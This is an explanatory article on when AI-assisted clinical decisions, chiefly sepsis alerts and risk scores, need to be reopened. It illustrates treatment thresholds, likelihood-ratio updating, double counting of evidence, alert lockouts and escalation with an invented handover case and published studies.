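# Reopening AI-assisted clinical decisions when the patient, the evidence or the risk changes

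## What is signed off, and what can change afterwards

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse information about a particular patient when a decision is due. It may produce a risk score, an alert, a classification of a scan or a written recommendation. The clinician considers this output, makes a decision and signs it off. The decision then stands for the time being, and other people act on it for hours or days. During that time, the patient may get worse or recover, a laboratory may report a late result, or the software's maker may find a fault. Reopening a decision means considering it afresh using what is now known, whether or not the answer changes.

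Most of the examples below concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Many hospitals use software to screen for it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs can be mistaken for those of a harmless virus.

### The tools

An early-warning score estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating and is recalculated repeatedly. The most widely used one for sepsis comes from Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records. Its model scores every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a competing tool from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis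 Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). The university credits its tool with cutting sepsis deaths by nearly 20%.

An image reader analyses medical scans or photographs, for instance to locate a suspected nodule. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classes all such software as a medical device. Some other decision support software is exempt if a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, because the FDA doubts the clinician would have time for the review.

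A risk calculator uses a few facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, often over a period of years. The PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, are a current example. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* presents them as the first step in deciding on cholesterol treatment.

In an example from *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a language model drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is declining. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* describes a more constrained design, in which the clinician enters patient data and a question, and the system searches a curated database and gives a reference for each point in its answer.

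The sepsis tool recalculates its score every 15 minutes while the patient is in the hospital, but a scan reading, ten-year risk estimate or drafted dose stays the same until someone reruns the tool that produced it.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a tool estimates at 14:00 that a patient has a 4% risk of sepsis. It has no result for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. Dr A examines the patient and signs "viral illness, observe". Dr B takes over at 19:00. At 20:40 the laboratory reports a raised lactate. The next day the patient moves to another hospital.

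*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026), a narrative review by an emergency physician, lists "viral fever" as a provisional label that may conceal sepsis, among other diagnoses. Kshatri considers it safer to write that the fever is likely viral but that pending platelet, lactate or culture results need review. Kshatri also considers it unsafe to hand over a patient with the instruction "observe" and no stated trigger for calling a senior doctor or repeating a test.

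### From the patient to the signature

*Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) describes a chain from the patient's true condition to observations, recorded evidence, a belief about the patient and finally a human decision. The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and Pissarra and Souza work for a company that builds software for this purpose. Still, the chain is a good guide to what becomes fixed at each step.

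The data are fixed first. At 14:00 the software has only what staff have measured and recorded, which may not match the patient's true condition. How it handles missing data depends on its design. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested an Epic model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The model calculated a score even when laboratory values were missing, and if the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, it treated the patient as breathing room air. By contrast, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from the first hour whenever a blood count was missing, because Epic's own testing had found those scores highly variable. That rule removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at their four sites. A score of 4% calculated without a lactate is therefore less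 reassuring than the same score calculated with a normal lactate, although the two look identical on a screen. The FDA recommends that the output itself flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The output also depends on the software version, and the version number may not identify the exact model used. Each of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study tuned the second Epic model on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, Oregon 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35 and Emory 37. A score of 30 would therefore have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at MetroHealth or Emory. The patient in the invented case changes hospitals, and a score alone in the transfer letter would mean little to the receiving hospital.

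The software also predicts something narrower than what the clinician wants to know. Dutta and colleagues ran one model on 198,494 hospital encounters and checked it against three official definitions of sepsis. One definition counted 5,832 encounters as sepsis, another 3,881 and the third 2,366. The model's ability to rank septic patients above others was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores it gave patients were not probabilities, so a 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The invented tool does print a percentage, but Dr A would still need to know which definition of sepsis the 4% is based on, and whether it covers the next four hours or the whole stay.

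Dr A contributes next, and can overturn the output. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was told to give an elderly woman rapid intravenous fluids because a protocol required them after a sepsis alert. At the bedside, Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

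Sign-off is the recorded act by which a clinician adopts a judgement and becomes answerable for it. US hospital rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), require every entry in a medical record to be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible. This records who decided and when, but not the data cut-off, the software version or the question being answered. For language models, *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* asks developers to disclose the model's version, its data sources and the time window of the key variables. Without such details, a colleague who opens the record at 20:40 can see that Dr A accepted a low-risk estimate but cannot tell that it was made without a lactate result.

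### What can change

The patient's condition is the most obvious thing that can change. A chemotherapy dose that was appropriate on Monday may be toxic by Thursday if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. If a doctor cut the dose because of poor kidney function, it may be too low once the kidneys recover.

The evidence can also change while the patient stays the same. The lactate result at 20:40 could reflect either kind of change. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes between when staff collect a sample, when the laboratory produces the result and when the result becomes available. If a nurse drew the blood at 13:50 and the laboratory was slow, the lactate was already high when Dr A signed, and 20:40 is only its awareness time, when the result reached the people and systems caring for the patient. If the nurse drew it at 20:00, the result describes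 a patient six hours further into an illness, who may have been fine at 14:00. Dr B has to review the decision in both cases, but only the first points to a delay in the laboratory.

New evidence can also come from outside the patient's record. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for storing clinical records, gives the example of a 2025 creatinine result, which measures kidney function. If a guideline changes a risk threshold in 2027, the recorded result should stay the same, but its implications for the patient's medication may change.

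Cholesterol treatment went through such a shift when the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 guideline and introduced the PREVENT equations. It draws on evidence up to late 2024, so a guideline has a data cut-off too. The new equations tend to give risks 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). A patient whose ten-year risk was 8% might now be at 4% to 4.8% with no change in their health. The threshold for considering drugs also fell, to 3%, which epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) treats as roughly equal to the former 7.5%. A doctor who compared a new risk of 4.5% with the old 7.5% threshold would wrongly conclude that the patient no longer needed to be considered for drugs. Anyone who updates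 a tool but keeps its old threshold risks the same mistake.

The third kind of change is in the risk of leaving the decision unchanged. Suppose the surgeons in the invented case plan to give the patient an artificial hip the next morning. The chance of sepsis is still 4%, but a missed infection could now spread to the implant, so 4% may be too high to go ahead with surgery even though it was low enough to keep watching the patient. In decision theory terms, the treatment threshold has moved but the probability has not. The risk can also change if a patient who agreed to be observed in hospital overnight decides to go home, where nobody will monitor them.

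A newly found weakness in the tool also belongs here. Unlike a correction, it gives a reason to doubt the patient's old number without supplying a new one. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an outside evaluation of the first Epic sepsis model, which found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Missing so many cases makes the absence of an alert less reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in ten has sepsis and that the tool correctly gives no alert for 85% of the others. If it catches 80% of cases, the absence of an alert lowers a patient's chance of sepsis from 10% to about 2.5%. If it catches 33%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Every past decision that relied on the absence of an alert is then in question, and a look-back is the organised review of those decisions.

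The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, already has guidance on much of this. Its *Decision making and consent* covers decisions that patients make about their own treatment, and lists six situations in which review is particularly important. In four, something has changed or may have changed: the patient's condition, the patient's mind, the planned treatment, or what is known about benefits and harms. The other two are that a colleague saw the patient first and that significant time has passed. Both make it more likely that a change has gone unnoticed, and both apply to Dr B at 19:00. The GMC also asks doctors to consider regularly reviewing a decision to take no action, and "observe" is close to such a decision.

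### Reopening, monitoring, auditing and hindsight

Monitoring is the routine collection of observations, and a hospital can do a lot of it without reopening a decision. In Michigan, the Epic model produced a median of 93 scores per patient. A nurse may chart a rising pulse every hour for a patient recorded as having a viral illness, and that diagnosis stays on the chart until somebody asks whether it is still right.

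An audit examines the tool across many patients. Wong and colleagues' study covered 227,091 encounters, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* proposes logging where data comes from so that hospitals can audit continuously. An audit can establish that a score is unreliable in general, but not whether Dr A's patient has sepsis.

Hindsight is harder to keep apart, since it concerns the same patient and the same decision. Pissarra and Souza's remedy is to attach two clocks to every belief, one for when people knew something and one for the moment in the patient's illness that the knowledge is about. Applied to the invented case, the clocks separate three questions:

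| Question | Knowledge as of | Patient's condition at |
|---|---|---|
| Was Dr A's decision sound? | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| What was wrong with the patient when Dr A signed? | 20:40 | 14:00 |
| What should the team do now? | 20:40 | 20:40 |

The last row describes reopening. Judging with hindsight means answering the question in the first row with knowledge from the second. This mistake is easy to make with a database, because a record read months later shows the lactate result beside the 14:00 score. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore recommends that researchers preserve each version of the record and never fill in earlier moments with final values. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) presents OrthoPilot, software with this rule built in. When researchers test OrthoPilot on an old case, a filter hides patient data recorded after the decision. In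 live use, it receives new results as soon as they enter the record.

A decision can thus be right when signed and wrong to keep. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, put this into a formula. Their setting is everyday assistants, not medicine. In their example a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30, the assistant chooses well, and at 18:40 the grid operator announces a power cut in that district. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, then

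chance that it still holds at the time of action = e^(−λ × age of the data at the decision) × e^(−λ × time from decision to action).

Better data at the moment of decision improves only the first factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient without sepsis develops it at a constant rate of 5% per hour. If fresh data show at 14:00 that the patient is not septic, the probability that this is still true at 20:40 is about 72%. If the data are already two hours old at 14:00, the probability is about 65%. Only information that arrives after 14:00 can raise it above 72%. A constant rate is a crude assumption for an acute illness, in which danger comes in phases, but there would still be a limit if the rate were different.

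In Merimi and colleagues' restaurant example, each decision has a revision deadline and a single time when somebody carries it out. The user sits down to dinner at 20:30 or goes elsewhere. In the hospital example, staff carry out "observe" afresh every hour from 14:00 onwards, so it can become the wrong thing to do at any point in the night, and they have no set deadline for checking it.

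## When a change is large enough to reopen a decision

Dr B will receive a lot of new information during the night, and most of it should not change the plan to observe. To recognise the information that should change it, Dr B needs to know the current probability of sepsis and the treatment threshold, which is the probability above which treating is likely to do more good than harm.

### The treatment threshold

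S. G. Pauker and J. P. Kassirer introduced the threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. The benefit, B, is how much better a patient with the disease does with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse a patient without the disease does with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

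p > H ÷ (H + B).

Suppose that in the invented case antibiotics help a patient with sepsis nine times as much as they harm a patient with a virus. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9, the threshold for treating is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Treating 100 patients who each had a 4% risk of sepsis would do 4 × 9 = 36 units of good and 96 units of harm, so on these figures Dr A was right to hold off. At a risk of 10%, good and harm are equal at 90 units each.

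The nine-to-one ratio is made up, and a real one would be hard to agree on. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international sepsis guideline, lists side effects, damage to the body's normal bacteria and antibiotic resistance among the harms of unnecessary treatment. Resistance mostly harms other patients, so the threshold depends partly on whether the doctor counts that harm.

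Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues tested whether doctors behave as the formula predicts (*How do physicians decide to treat*, 2014). They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a possible blood clot in the lung or a possible relapse of leukaemia. In the clot cases, the probability of a clot stayed at 50% while the benefits and harms of treatment varied. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. However, the instructions stated the rule, so the survey does not show that doctors would apply it unprompted. A model that also allowed for intuition and regret matched the answers better than the formula alone.

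### Updating the risk

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding points to a disease. It is the proportion of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the proportion of people without the disease who have it. To use it, Dr B first converts the probability into odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p). Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a raised lactate has a likelihood ratio of 4. The calculation at 20:40 is:

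- The old risk of 4% is odds of 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 0.042.
- Multiplying by 4 gives new odds of 0.167.
- Converting back, 0.167 ÷ 1.167 is a risk of 14.3%.

The new risk is above the 10% threshold, so on these figures Dr B should now favour treatment. The ratio of 4 is realistic. According to the German *S3 guideline on sepsis*, updated in 2025, lactate is raised in 66% to 83% of patients with sepsis and normal in 80% to 85% of those without it. These rates imply a ratio of about 3.3 to 5.5 and a new risk of about 12% to 19%.

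The likelihood ratio has to match the question. *Predictive value of SOFA, PCT, Lactate, qSOFA and their combinations for mortality*, a meta-analysis, covers patients who already have sepsis. In these patients, a raised lactate increases the probability of death from 20% to 36%, which implies a ratio of about 2.2. If Dr B mistakenly used that ratio to estimate the risk of sepsis, the result would be 8.4%, which is below the threshold.

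The 1975 formula applies when no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer added testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Between the two, the test result should decide whether to treat. Suppose lactate is raised in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others, and the blood test does no harm. The thresholds are then sepsis probabilities of about 3% and 31%. The patient's probability of 4% was already between them, so a lactate result could change the treatment. Dr A could reasonably sign "observe" at 14:00, but should also have made sure that a lactate test was under way and written down that a raised result would reopen the decision.

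A large change in risk does not always call for a change in treatment:

| Old risk | New risk | Relative change | Crosses the 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10 times | No |
| 4% | 14.3% | 3.6 times | Yes |
| 9% | 11% | 1.2 times | Yes |
| 30% | 90% | 3 times | No, already above it |

The tenfold rise in the first row is the largest relative change, but it leaves the patient below the threshold, though it might still justify more frequent observations. The patient in the last row should already be on antibiotics, but the rise could affect other decisions, such as whether to move them to intensive care. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a doctor's choice to act or not. After an error in QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator, British reviewers likewise sorted patients by whether their risk estimate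 crossed a threshold.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by 4 is correct only if the tool did not use the lactate to calculate the 4%. That is true in the invented case, because the tool had no lactate result at 14:00. But suppose the tool recalculates at 20:45 with the lactate included and shows 14.3%. If Dr B then multiplies the odds by 4 again for the raised lactate, the risk comes out at 40% because Dr B has counted the same blood test twice.

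The mistake is harder to spot when the score used something closely related to lactate. A failing circulation can raise the pulse, lower the blood pressure and raise the lactate together. Babu, Thomas and Chakrapani (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Triage Shock Index in Predicting Hyperlactatemia*, tested how well a combination of heart rate and blood pressure predicts a high lactate in emergency patients with sepsis. To the extent that it does, a score based on pulse and blood pressure already contains some of the information in the lactate. Dr B would then need a likelihood ratio calculated from patients with similar pulse and blood pressure. Suppose lactate is raised in 80% of such patients with sepsis and 40% of those without. The ratio is 2, the new risk is 7.7%, and the patient stays below the threshold.

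The opposite mistake is possible if the tool fills in a missing lactate with a normal value, much as one Epic model treats a patient with no oxygen entry as breathing room air. The 4% would then already have been lowered for a normal result that nobody had obtained. Using the 80% and 20% figures again, Dr B would have to undo that reduction before adding the real result, and the correct risk would be 40%, not 14.3%. Rerunning the tool with the lactate included and using the new score alone is safer.

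Djulbegovic and colleagues describe another form of double counting, which affects the threshold itself. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may need to stay on a blood thinner. If "disease" means another clot, and the drug's benefit is also measured in clots avoided, the same clots count towards both the probability and the benefit. Their solution is to treat the patient's tendency to clot as certain and ask how high the risk of another clot must be. The threshold is then the harm of the drug divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If the drug caused a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and a bleed was as bad as a clot, the threshold would be 2.5%. A sepsis tool that predicts onset over the next few hours may raise the same problem, since early treatment could prevent the onset it predicts.

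### What the formula leaves out

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the assumptions behind the 1975 formula: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and its benefit and harm are fixed. But treatment can fail, and *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) adds that risk to the model. Suppose the benefit of 9 applies only when the antibiotics work, and they work in two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The expected benefit falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 14.3%, which equals the patient's risk after the lactate result. Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects. For a patient who gave the harm twice the weight, the original threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. A risk slightly above the threshold is therefore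 a good reason to reopen the decision, but Dr B may still reasonably decide to wait.

The estimate of risk is uncertain too. If the true risk at 14:00 was 2%, the lactate result raises it to 7.5%, and if it was 8%, to 26%. If Dr B had to choose immediately, it would be sensible to use the best average estimate. When there is time, the uncertainty is a reason to get more information, for instance by repeating the lactate or asking a senior colleague to examine the patient.

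Scores also fluctuate at random. A tool that recalculates every 15 minutes might show 9%, 11%, 9% and 11% within an hour, although the patient's condition has not changed. A doctor who followed a single threshold of 10% would reverse the plan three times. Separate thresholds for starting and stopping reduce the problem: Dr B might start antibiotics above 10% and stop them only below 5%. The formula itself can justify such a gap. Once a patient has had the first doses, some of the harm has already happened. If half of it remains and the benefit of continuing is still 9, the threshold for continuing is 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5%. (Some alert systems deal with fluctuations through a lockout, which blocks repeat alerts for a set time.)

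Sepsis guidance already uses different evidence for starting and stopping antibiotics. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest that doctors use clinical evaluation alone to decide whether to start them. When the best length of treatment is unclear, the guidelines suggest also using procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, to help decide when to stop. In septic shock, the initial target is a mean blood pressure of 65 mm Hg, but a range of about 5 mm Hg either side is acceptable because staff cannot hold it at exactly 65.

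If the thresholds for starting and stopping antibiotics are far apart, a patient with a virus could stay on them for days because the score stays around 6%. SCCM's guidance therefore tells clinicians to keep looking for other diagnoses, and to stop antibiotics if they find or strongly suspect another cause in a patient with no confirmed infection.

Whether the doctor can undo the action also matters. Dr B can stop antibiotics the next day, but a surgeon cannot undo an operation. It makes sense to require stronger evidence before an irreversible step and to act earlier when a step is easy to reverse. Observation is easy to reverse at first, but damage done while the patient waits may be permanent.

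The faster that damage builds up, the less time Dr B has to gather information. Prescott and colleagues recommend giving antibiotics, ideally within an hour, to anyone with possible septic shock and to patients without shock who probably have sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest investigating rapidly and, if the concern remains, giving antibiotics within three hours of first suspecting sepsis. If Dr B first suspects sepsis at 20:40, the limit is 23:40. When infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring closely.

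The evidence for these time limits is weak. Prescott and colleagues combined a review of 42 observational studies, covering 190,896 patients, with two newer observational studies and two randomised trials. Earlier antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in septic shock, but the results were also compatible with no difference. The two trials found no reduction in deaths, but most of their patients did not have shock, and antibiotic timing differed between the groups by well under three hours. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 adults, found that timely antibiotics were associated with lower 30-day mortality even after adjusting for symptoms and other patient characteristics. It was also observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

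The guideline and the formula can also lead to different decisions. At a risk of 14.3%, the patient is six times as likely not to have sepsis as to have it. Prescott and colleagues call sepsis "unlikely" when another diagnosis is more likely and "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely, but they give no percentages for these terms. If Dr B puts the patient in the "unlikely" group, the guideline favours withholding antibiotics, whereas the formula with a benefit of 9 favours giving them. The guideline also warns against using any single blood marker to rule sepsis in or out. Dr B should therefore respond to the raised lactate by examining the patient promptly, which should help determine the patient's group.

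### When staff cannot check everyone

The formula applies to one patient at a time, but Dr B may be responsible for dozens. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many patients a tool should flag when staff have time to check only some of them. In its main example, a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being put forward for a check, and any other patient has a 10% chance. If there are more requests than staff can handle, the checks are allocated at random among the patients put forward.

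In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a tool ranks the patients perfectly. If the tool always flags the top 40, staff receive 30 requests on average. If they have time for 40 checks, ten go unused. Flagging the top 60 would use those ten checks and raise the expected number of patients found who need care from 21 to 26. If staff have time for only 10 checks, the tool should flag about 30 patients, because extra requests from lower-risk patients would take checks from those at higher risk. This raises the expected number found only from 7.0 to 7.1. Most of the loss in this example comes from unused staff time.

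Chan and colleagues derive a rule that deals with both problems. The tool should flag at least enough patients to fill the available time. When time is very short, it should still flag some of the highest-risk patients, so that routine requests do not take nearly all the places. In their example of a physician assistant who covers 200 patients in an eight-hour shift, the tool should flag 60 patients if there is time for 50 checks, and 20 if there is time for 30. If there is time for only 20, routine requests would fill the shift, but the Epic model should still flag the top 8%, or 16 patients.

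They then simulated such shifts using records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Fixed thresholds that always flagged the top 20% or top 40% found up to 40% fewer patients with sepsis than the best threshold. A hospital using a fixed threshold would need about 67% more staff time to make up a 40% loss. The more accurate model was also not always more useful. The Epic model ranked patients better overall than a model the researchers trained themselves (0.826 against 0.806). But when staff had time for only 10 to 30 checks, the researchers' model found 13% more patients with sepsis on average, because it did better among the highest-risk patients.

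These results come from a simulation, and the 10% and 60% figures are a clinical collaborator's estimates. The simulation also chose patients at random, while in practice staff may see the patients with the highest scores first. The researchers simulated that order too, and fixed thresholds still lost up to 50% when staff time was scarce.

A hospital therefore needs to set its alert threshold separately from its treatment threshold. On a ward with many very sick patients, a risk of 14.3% might be too low to justify one of the few available checks, while on a quieter ward it would be high enough. The patient would benefit equally from antibiotics on either ward. If a staff shortage pushes the alert threshold above 10%, some patients who should be reconsidered for treatment will not trigger an alert, and the hospital will need another way to find them.

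## How hospitals notice that a decided case has changed

Dr A's plan to observe the patient will stand until something makes a clinician look at it again. Hospital software can prompt this by recalculating a patient's risk around the clock and sending an alert when it gets too high, or by recalculating it at set points in care, such as just before a doctor chooses a drug. A hospital can also schedule a second look in advance, or search its records for abnormal results that nobody has acted on.

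### Repeated scoring

The simplest scoring tools count abnormal vital signs. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that five Saudi hospitals used in the SCREEN trial. The software gives a patient one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, one for a breathing rate of 22 or higher, and one for reduced consciousness. Two points within 12 hours set off an alert. Nurses on these wards record vital signs every four hours and consciousness every 12, so if a patient deteriorates just after a round, hours may pass before a new reading can raise the score.

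This tool would not react to the lactate result at 20:40 in the invented case, because lactate is not one of its inputs. NEWS2, the standard early-warning score in England's National Health Service, would not react either. It uses vital signs and leaves out laboratory results, age and frailty, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

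An older tool from the same Saudi health system did include lactate. Alsolamy, Al Salamah and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*, tested it in a large emergency department in Riyadh. It looked for two groups of signs:

- General signs of illness: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, a breathing rate above 20, or an abnormal white blood cell count.
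- Signs of failing organs: low blood pressure, low blood oxygen, or a lactate above 2 mmol/L.

The alert required two general signs and one organ sign, or two organ signs. Suppose the patient in the invented case has a fever and a pulse of 100. At 14:00 these two general signs are not enough to set off the alert. At 20:40 the lactate result adds an organ sign, which sets it off.

Over four months, 49,838 patients came to the Riyadh department, and doctors diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock in 220. The tool flagged 977 patients, including 205 of the 220 (93%), so about one in five flagged patients had the condition. Alerts came a median of four hours before doctors referred the patient to intensive care. The actual warning time was probably shorter, since a doctor may suspect sepsis well before making a referral.

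Tools that learn from past patients can use many more inputs, but they produce many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated the workload from the second Epic model at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the hospital system, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for every one followed by sepsis within four hours.

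Such tools can also look better in a study than on the ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. Researchers usually judge a tool by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. By that method, the model's ability to rank patients was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. It fell to 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues counted every score separately. The lower figure is closer to Dr B's situation, because Dr B sees the current score and cannot know whether it will be the highest of the stay. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites, where the figure for individual scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the site and how far ahead the model had to predict.

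A hospital also has to choose the rule that turns scores into alerts. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, compared three rules using blood pressure recordings from surgery. The first set off an alert as soon as the forecast crossed a threshold. The second required two crossings in a row, five minutes apart. The third kept the alert on until the forecast fell below half the threshold, a version of the separate starting and stopping thresholds described earlier. How well the alerts predicted episodes of low blood pressure depended on the rule and threshold as well as on the forecast.

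When an alert stayed on through several episodes, Zhao credited it with only one. This makes sense because an alert that is already on cannot signal anything new. A sepsis warning that has been on Dr B's screen since the afternoon will look the same after the lactate result as before.

### Lockouts

A tool that recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes could send 96 alerts a day if the score stayed above the threshold. Most systems therefore use a lockout to block repeat alerts.

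In Riyadh, the length of the lockout depended on the clinician's answer. The alert stopped for 48 hours if the clinician suspected severe sepsis or septic shock, and for 24 hours if not. It stopped indefinitely if the patient's resuscitation status ruled out intensive care, even though such a patient might still want antibiotics on an ordinary ward. The later SCREEN tool halved the timed lockouts, to 24 hours for suspected cases and 12 hours for the others.

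Other systems use very different limits. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* describes a 15-minute lockout for a tool that predicts low blood pressure in intensive care. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour lockout for the Epic model. The lockout greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

A lockout can outlast the shift of the doctor who started it. Suppose that, in the invented case, the patient's vital signs had already triggered a sepsis alert at 14:05 and Dr A had immediately answered "no". The table shows when a tool that includes lactate could next send an alert under each of these lockouts.

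| Lockout | Next possible alert | Delay after the lactate result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14:20 | None |
| 8 hours | 22:05 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 12 hours | 02:05 | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| 24 hours | 14:05 the next day | 17 hours 25 minutes |

With a 12-hour or 24-hour lockout, the tool would still be silent at 23:40, when the guideline's three-hour limit for antibiotics runs out. The 24-hour lockout might not end until after the patient had left for the other hospital. Dr A's answer at 14:05 was about the patient's condition then, but the software would also apply it to evidence that arrived more than six hours later.

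Dr B may not realise that this has happened, because the screen shows no alert either when the patient's risk is low or when a lockout is running. The SCREEN tool deals with part of the problem. A doctor who opens the file can answer "I am not from the primary team" or "remind me later", and the message then reappears the next time a doctor opens the file. This stops a visiting specialist from silencing the alert for everyone else, but it would not help Dr B, because Dr A was on the primary team and gave a definite answer.

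A hospital could show the lockout and its end time beside the patient's name, or cancel the lockout whenever a new doctor takes over. It could also let certain new evidence, such as a first lactate result, override the lockout. The last two options would bring back some repeat alerts, but only after the doctor changes or new evidence arrives.

### Getting the alert to someone who will act

An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Riyadh, the alert appeared on a nurse's work list with an instruction to page a doctor. The SCREEN tool notifies the bedside nurse and sends a message with a sound to the nurse in charge of the ward. It also shows the doctor a pop-up, but only when the doctor opens the patient's file. If Dr B is busy with another patient at 20:40, the pop-up will have no effect until a nurse calls.

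Passive displays are easy to miss. An intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota used a system that showed a yellow icon when it detected severe sepsis. The icon stayed on for at least six hours unless staff completed a set of treatment steps or switched it off. An icon that appeared at 14:05 would still have been there when Dr B took over at 19:00. For *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (2017), Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues asked 12 clinicians to reply by email whenever they saw an icon or received a text page about sepsis. The clinicians acknowledged 3% of the 148 icon alerts, with a median reply time of 274 minutes, and 51% of the 156 pages, with a median of two minutes. The pages were simulated, and some clinicians may have seen an icon without sending an email, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of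 it.

Escalation means passing an unanswered alert to somebody else. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* (Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 surgical patients at a London hospital. A sensor on the chest measured pulse, breathing and temperature every two minutes. If a reading stayed outside the normal range for ten minutes, the patient's nurse received an alert on a smartphone. If nobody answered, the system sent a reminder after 15 minutes and alerted the senior nurse after 30.

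Nurses still acknowledged only 27 of the 51 alerts, and took an average of 154 minutes to do so. The most common explanation they gave was that the patient had been eating, talking or sleeping. Some alerts led staff to refer three patients to a senior clinician and start two on treatment for suspected sepsis. But the system escalated alerts only to other nurses on the same ward, who were likely to be busy at the same times.

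Staff at the SCREEN hospitals answered alerts more often. Doctors acknowledged 72% of alerts on wards with the active system, and nurses 73%, according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises clinical trials. The hospitals gave managers a running count of unanswered alerts for each ward and discussed the results with staff every two weeks.

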